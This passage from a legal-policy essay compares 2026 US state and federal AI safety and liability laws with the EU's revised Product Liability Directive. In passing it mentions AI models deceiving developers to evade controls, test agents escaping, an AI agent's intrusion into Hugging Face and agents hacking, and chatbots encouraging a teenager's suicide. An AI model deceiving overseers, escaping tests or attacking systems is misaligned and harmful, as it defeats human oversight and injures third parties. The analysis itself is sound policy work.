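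A second case, in Minnesota, is closer to developer liability. A new state law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or piece of software from letting users use AI to create fake nude images of real people. The penalty is up to $500,000, and according to xAI's complaint, a company can be liable even if it didn't know what the user was doing. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the Justice Department filed a statement on August 18 warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law. The judge heard arguments the next day and said he would rule soon.

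xAI has also sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Cooper and colleagues report that the trial judge refused to block that law and that xAI appealed.

None of these cases challenges SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, and the Justice Department appears not to have sued over any of the three. The equal protection argument against Colorado wouldn't help it challenge them, because a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't involve race or sex. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the most burdensome state laws by March 11, 2026, but had published no list by the end of April. The order may still have influenced legislators who feared a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money, though any such influence is difficult to measure.

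In November, the Justice Department formed another AI task force, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. It will work with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). This could lead to more federal cases against people who misuse AI, and perhaps against developers, but it doesn't affect whether states can regulate AI.

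### The White House framework and third-party crimes

Only Congress can replace state AI laws with a national standard, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework recommending how it should do so. The framework proposed that states keep their generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud, but not regulate AI development or penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models.

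It is unclear whether "penalise" covers only fines and other civil penalties or also damages. If it covers only penalties, the framework would stop a state from punishing a developer for a hacker's crime, but the hacker's victims could still sue the developer. If it also covers damages, the framework would bar many of the negligence claims that arise from misuse. Developers could argue for the broader reading by citing *Riegel*, in which the Court treated a damages award as a form of regulation. The framework's promise to preserve general laws supports the narrower reading, because negligence law is very general.

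In the earlier example of an attack on a hospital network, the patients could collect $30 million from the developer and $20 million from the deployer under several liability. If federal law barred their claim against the developer, they would collect only the $20 million. Under joint and several liability, they might still recover everything from the deployer, but the deployer could no longer get any of that money back from the developer.

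The framework would protect a developer less if its own model malfunctioned. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, or an agent escapes from a test, there may be no third party who broke the law. The proposal therefore resembles the gun industry's liability shield, but lacks the exception for companies that knowingly break certain laws.

### Blackburn's draft and a federal duty of care

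Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much more detailed draft the same month, called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but preserve generally applicable law, including the common law. It would also place a duty of care on AI developers and, like the AI LEAD Act, let injured people sue them over defective products. The bill would probably displace SB 53, but a family suing over a chatbot would keep its state claims and gain a federal one.

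Blackburn's draft shows that a federal law can preempt state rules and also make developers liable. The president, a fellow Republican, wanted a national standard to free companies from state rules, but her version would expose them to more lawsuits.

Reports in September 2026 described another Senate draft that would impose a duty of care. A federal duty can help victims or hurt them, depending on who can enforce it and whether it replaces state law. If injured people can sue under it and it is added to state law, a plaintiff in a state with unfavourable courts gains a second claim. She loses her existing claim if only officials can enforce the federal duty and it replaces the states' own duties. SB 1047 avoided that problem by preserving existing rights.

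### What the Great American AI Act took from the states

The clearest evidence that state laws have influenced Congress is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the CLAIM Act, released in June. Trahan's office explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* that the draft would turn leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the texts and confirmed that the draft draws on the state laws, with several changes.

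| | State frontier laws | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same |
| Minimum revenue for a frontier developer | None | Over $50 million |
| Catastrophic harm | Must come from a single incident | Need not come from a single incident |
| Critical safety incident | Usually requires actual harm, but includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | Requires no actual harm, but leaves out deception |
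| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 24 hours everywhere if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |
| Outside audits | Illinois only, every year from 2028 | Within a year of enactment, then every six months |

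The computing threshold originated with the federal government, so its reappearance in this draft is weak evidence of the states' influence. The duty to publish a safety plan is better evidence, because California made it law before Congress had anything similar.

OpenAI could have cited the lack of injuries as a reason not to report the Hugging Face intrusion as a loss of control under California's law, but not under the draft. The penalties are harder to compare. A developer that published its safety plan 30 days late could face a penalty of up to $30 million under the draft, but only $1 million under California's law if a court counted the delay as one violation. But the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft may be more lenient overall, because officials enforcing state law might be able to count several violations on the same day.

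The auditors would also do more than those in Illinois. The federal government would license them, and they would assess whether a developer's precautions against catastrophe were adequate as well as whether it had followed the law. An auditor's report that identified a serious weakness could help a plaintiff prove negligence, since it would be strong evidence of what the developer knew. The plaintiff might have trouble getting the report, though. State attorneys general could request the non-public information, but the draft apparently gives victims no similar right.

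The congressional draft mostly borrows provisions that governors had been willing to sign. It omits SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases and its provision for damages.

### Which state laws and lawsuits the draft would leave alone

For three years, the draft would bar states from having or enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws but preempt others, such as California's AB 2013 and part of its law on watermarking AI images. This distinction matters to the public because federal duties would replace those in the frontier laws, while only voluntary standards would replace the watermarking rule. It matters less to the states. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the bar to affect the same three frontier laws most, so California could no longer enforce its own version. Its attorney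 general could enforce the federal law, but its legislature couldn't strengthen it.

The draft would therefore work as a temporary ceiling on state rules about development, while leaving states free to regulate deployment and what follows it. The line between development and deployment is awkward to draw. A duty to test a model for biological dangers during training clearly regulates development. But SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model might survive because it applies at deployment, even though a developer could comply only by changing how it built the model.

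Injured people would fare much better than state legislatures under the draft. Trahan's office says it would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, so the Raine family's lawsuit could continue. The wording also helps injured people, because the bar on state laws closely resembles the "law or regulation" clause in the boating statute, which the Court in *Sprietsma* held did not cover common-law claims. A developer could still make an argument based on *Geier*, but it would be hard to win.

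The federal draft might preempt a state statute that created new liability for AI. For example, the Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would make developers strictly liable for developing and training frontier models. A court could decide that this specifically regulates development and is neither common law nor a general law. If the same state's supreme court had instead declared frontier development abnormally dangerous, victims could argue that the rule was common law and therefore preserved. The federal draft could thus protect a new liability rule made by judges but not the same rule made by elected legislators, which seems hard to justify.

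### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Others objected to overriding state laws at all.

Obernolte and Trahan revised the sections on frontier models and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors from both parties. After seven weeks of consultation, the sponsors narrowed the preemption of state law and strengthened the rules on audits and reporting, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft but endorsed the bill. The bill would still limit state law, and Representative Scott Peters praised it for setting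 uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to Capitol Releases.

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected that the bill would preempt state safeguards and that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The first objection is strongest if Congress adopts weak rules and then fails to update them, because states couldn't fill the gap. An expiry date like the one in the June draft reduces that danger and gives companies that want to keep a national standard a reason to support renewal on terms the states can accept.

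In September, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) that 26 state attorneys general from both parties had also asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately. A federal floor would satisfy that request without taking away any of their powers.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A clause aimed at state safety statutes can also end lawsuits if it uses a word as broad as "requirements". Anthropic had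 opposed a liability shield for developers in Illinois, and a clear savings clause for the common law would keep its federal bill consistent with that position.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks the result could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democrats will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress therefore looks unlikely to simply wipe out state rules or to greatly increase developers' liability over the president's objections.

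The FRONTIER Act may be the easiest starting point for a compromise because it already has sponsors from both parties. Companies would get one set of safety rules, and Democrats could insist on preserving negligence and product liability claims in return. The hardest question would probably be developers' liability for crimes by third parties, since the White House wants to protect developers in these cases, where often nobody else can pay the victims.

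If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

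## Influence on other countries and the European Union's own rules

Neither California nor Congress can legislate for Germany or South Korea, but an American AI rule can still spread there, much as one state's law spreads to others, if companies follow it everywhere or legislators copy it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect in 2012 because companies and governments around the world had adopted so many European standards.

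### When companies carry a rule abroad

Bradford sets five conditions for companies to adopt one regulator's rule worldwide:

- The regulator controls a market too large for companies to abandon.
- It has the expertise and the legal power to enforce its rules.
- It chooses strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others too.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to local consumers.
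- Companies would find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for each market.

California's market is clearly large enough. The state has about 39 million people and one of the world's largest economies, and a developer that moved its head office to Texas would still want Californian customers. Its power to enforce is more doubtful. The attorney general can sue, but SB 53's penalties are low and the state has no specialised AI regulator. California also struggles to meet the strictness condition, because the European Union demands more on most points. A developer that already follows the European rules needs to change little for California except what it publishes.

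A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so one jurisdiction's rule about how to train or test the model affects the version used everywhere. If the rule is about release, the developer may be able to treat that market separately. In 2024, Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model to people and companies based in the EU, while offering them elsewhere.

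Rules on who pays damages apply only within one legal system, whether that of the EU or of an American state, but they can also make a product safer elsewhere. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million and would prevent $50 million of harm in the EU and $100 million in other countries. If only European law makes the developer pay for harm, the developer will build the safeguard, and people in other countries will benefit too. If the safeguard would prevent only $20 million of harm in the EU and the same $100 million elsewhere, the developer has no financial reason to build it, although it would prevent $120 million of harm in total.

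### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's main liability rule for AI is *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that didn't mention software. The new directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

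A manufacturer is liable, without proof of carelessness, if a defective product causes death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which could cover some of the delusions alleged in the American lawsuits. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains responsible for the harm that behaviour causes.

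Under the directive, information is also not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that bad medical advice is also only information. A claimant could reply that the software generated the advice for one user, so the defect is in how the software works. European courts will have to decide between these arguments, as American courts are doing.

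The directive excludes purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination unless they result from a kind of damage it covers. Only individuals can claim compensation, so Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't have used the directive against OpenAI. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, or if someone else took the product without its consent. Escaped test models and stolen weights are therefore as hard to cover under European product liability law as under American law.

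The rules on shared responsibility are much better for victims. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a third party's act doesn't reduce what they owe. The directive gives the example of a criminal who exploits a security flaw in a product. In the earlier example of an attack on a hospital network, an American jury assigned half the responsibility to an insolvent hacker. If the model was defective under European law, the developer couldn't reduce its liability by pointing to him. But the patients would first have to show that a model is defective because a criminal can use it to attack strangers, which is harder than showing that a product left its own users open to attack.

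Member states can't cap these damages or let companies exclude liability by contract. They therefore couldn't apply a law like Illinois bill SB 3444 to claims under the directive, or set a limit like the one for American nuclear plants. They generally can't make the product liability rules stricter either. In the terms used for Congress, the directive is both a floor and a ceiling, with a savings clause that preserves national negligence law.

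Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that shares a research model probably qualifies. A company that charges for software doesn't, and neither does one that collects personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. If a business builds the university's model into a commercial app, the business can be liable for the model's defects, but the university is not. Companies such as Meta and Moonshot AI, which give away weights to strengthen their paid business, are harder to classify. The directive covers free products supplied commercially, so I expect many of these releases to fall outside the exemption, particularly if the licence restricts what people may do with the model.

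### A claim against a model developer

Suppose a small company in Berlin launches a health app in January 2027, using an American developer's newly released model. A user follows the app's advice to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and the overdose damages her kidneys. Her lost earnings and care costs total €400,000. She can sue the app company as the manufacturer of the whole product. She can also sue the developer as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the app defective.

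She begins with little evidence beyond screenshots and medical records. If these make her claim plausible, the court must order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and the results of medical tests, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the companies to present technical material in a form she can understand. If the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the model was defective.

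The user can prove the defect by showing that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, and a tenfold overdose from a health app is arguably comparable. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume one if she shows that it is likely, without having to explain how the model works. Courts in many European countries normally demand more certainty than the American "more likely than not" standard, so this presumption may bring her burden closer to the American one.

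Causation is fairly easy to prove. Once she proves the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, and kidney damage is a typical result of some overdoses. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The result resembles the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, except that a developer can't win merely by proving that it was careful.

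The developer's best defence may be that the app's design caused the defect. The developer isn't liable if the Berlin company instructed the model always to recommend a dose, even without the necessary information. If the company substantially modified the model without the developer's involvement, the company becomes the manufacturer of the modified version.

The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the model was under its control. This would be hard to argue for an overdose, which ordinary testing can reveal, but more plausible for behaviour that no researcher had seen before. It is unclear how courts will reconcile this defence with the principle that manufacturers are responsible for unexpected behaviour.

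If the defences fail but the court finds the user 25% responsible because she ignored her pharmacist, her damages fall to €300,000. If the app company can pay only €50,000, the developer owes the other €250,000, even if their contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees. A notice telling users to consult a doctor wouldn't have made a defective app safe.

She may still have to collect damages from a company abroad. The directive lets her sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, which would help if the developer had no European assets. But someone who downloads a Chinese model directly from the internet may have no importer to sue. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He never brought the case, which would have raised difficult questions about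 which court could hear it and which country's law applied. The directive wouldn't help a European mayor in his position, because it doesn't cover damage to reputation.

### Which countries have adopted it

A directive requires member states to change their own laws, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three of the 27 as having finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

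Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament scheduled the final vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a coalition press release announced that week that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law covers apps and AI systems from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

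The delay matters because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. If the overdose happened in Vienna before Austria changed its law, the user would have to rely on the older rules, which don't clearly cover software. An Austrian judge would have to interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as possible. The user might also have a claim against the Austrian state for being late.

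National laws will also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that science couldn't have revealed the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for victims to show that proving their case is too difficult. The European Justice Forum, a business group, wants the European Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. The group's members have an interest in a narrow reading, but victims would also benefit from knowing what they have to prove.

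### The liability directive that Europe abandoned

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made negligence easier to prove without making developers strictly liable. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and could have presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused.

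The proposal would also have let a court presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output. The claimant would first have had to prove that the defendant broke a duty meant to prevent the harm, that this fault was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI did, and that the AI's output caused the damage. The presumption might have helped the plaintiff in the earlier example who could show only a 40% chance that proper testing would have prevented her injury.

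The directive could also have helped people with claims that product liability excludes, such as a job applicant rejected by a discriminatory system or a company whose computers an AI agent damaged. It wouldn't have created new kinds of compensation, so the company would still have needed a national law covering its loss.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The announcement came the same day US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, and some critics suspected American pressure. The timing is weak evidence for this, since the Commission must have prepared its plans before the speech. Lawmakers had also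 disagreed about whether the directive was necessary after the EU revised its product liability rules.

The Hugging Face intrusion revived the argument. In a debate on October 22, 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development, which would fill a gap in the Product Liability Directive. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman had floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But that Act mainly lets officials regulate and fine companies, and gives victims no general right to damages.

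Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that the Commission defended its decision to withdraw the directive. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain and argues for trying again. For now, someone whose claim falls outside product liability depends on national law, much as an American depends on state law.

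### SB 53 and the European code of practice

The closest European equivalent to SB 53 is the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it covers are binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

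| | California SB 53 | EU safety chapter and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations, with exceptions and additions |
| Safety plan | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a summary published where necessary |
| Release decision | Developer follows its own plan | Developer proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria |
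| Outside evaluation | Developer discloses whether it used any | Generally required, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| Damages for victims | None | None |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 600 times the Californian penalty for one violation. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than California's definition of a loss of control. According to Stanciuc, the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents. California's advantage is that the public, including a plaintiff's lawyer,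 can read the developer's safety plan.

The dates make it hard to establish that either government copied the other, despite the similarities. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act and its computing threshold in December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Work on the code began the day after Newsom vetoed that bill. Wiener added the main transparency rules to SB 53 on July 9, 2025, one day before the Commission published the final code, although drafts had been public for months.

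The wording of California's law shows little sign of direct copying from Europe's rules. Europe regulates "systemic risk", which includes harmful manipulation, while California regulates "catastrophic risk" and defines it by deaths, injuries and property damage. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports resembles one of Europe's, but Anthropic had asked for 15 days in its 2024 letter about SB 1047, which is a simpler, local explanation. California's legislators credited their own state's working group.

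A common origin is more likely. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and say a few jurisdictions had begun turning these practices into law. Some experts also worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, who had publicly supported SB 1047, helped lead the drafting of the code's safety rules, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and California's expert report.

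The clearest example of one system influencing the other is Illinois's failed SB 3444, which would have let a developer qualify for its liability shield by agreeing to follow the EU's rules for general-purpose models. This would have protected developers from American lawsuits without limiting claims under Europe's own product liability law.

### What other countries have copied

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, before California enacted SB 53, and the Act took effect in January 2026. A government decree applies the Act's safety duties to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Their developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for managing incidents. This threshold matches the American one, but it could have come from President Biden's 2023 order as easily as from SB 1047. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million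 won, or roughly $20,000, and the Act doesn't create a new right to damages.

No foreign law appears to have adopted an American state's liability rule for frontier AI. There was little to adopt, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and the laws that followed it left damages to existing law. California did ban the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but the EU had written a similar principle into its Product Liability Directive a year earlier.

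International declarations haven't filled the gap in liability rules. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* describes commitments on outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents, but none on compensating victims.

Countries have borrowed liability rules from one another before, though slowly. In 1963, California's supreme court held the maker of a power tool strictly liable after a piece of wood flew out of it and struck a man in the head. Most other states adopted the principle, and American law became one of the models for Europe's 1985 directive on defective products. Japan drew on the European directive for its own 1994 law, passed 31 years after the California decision.
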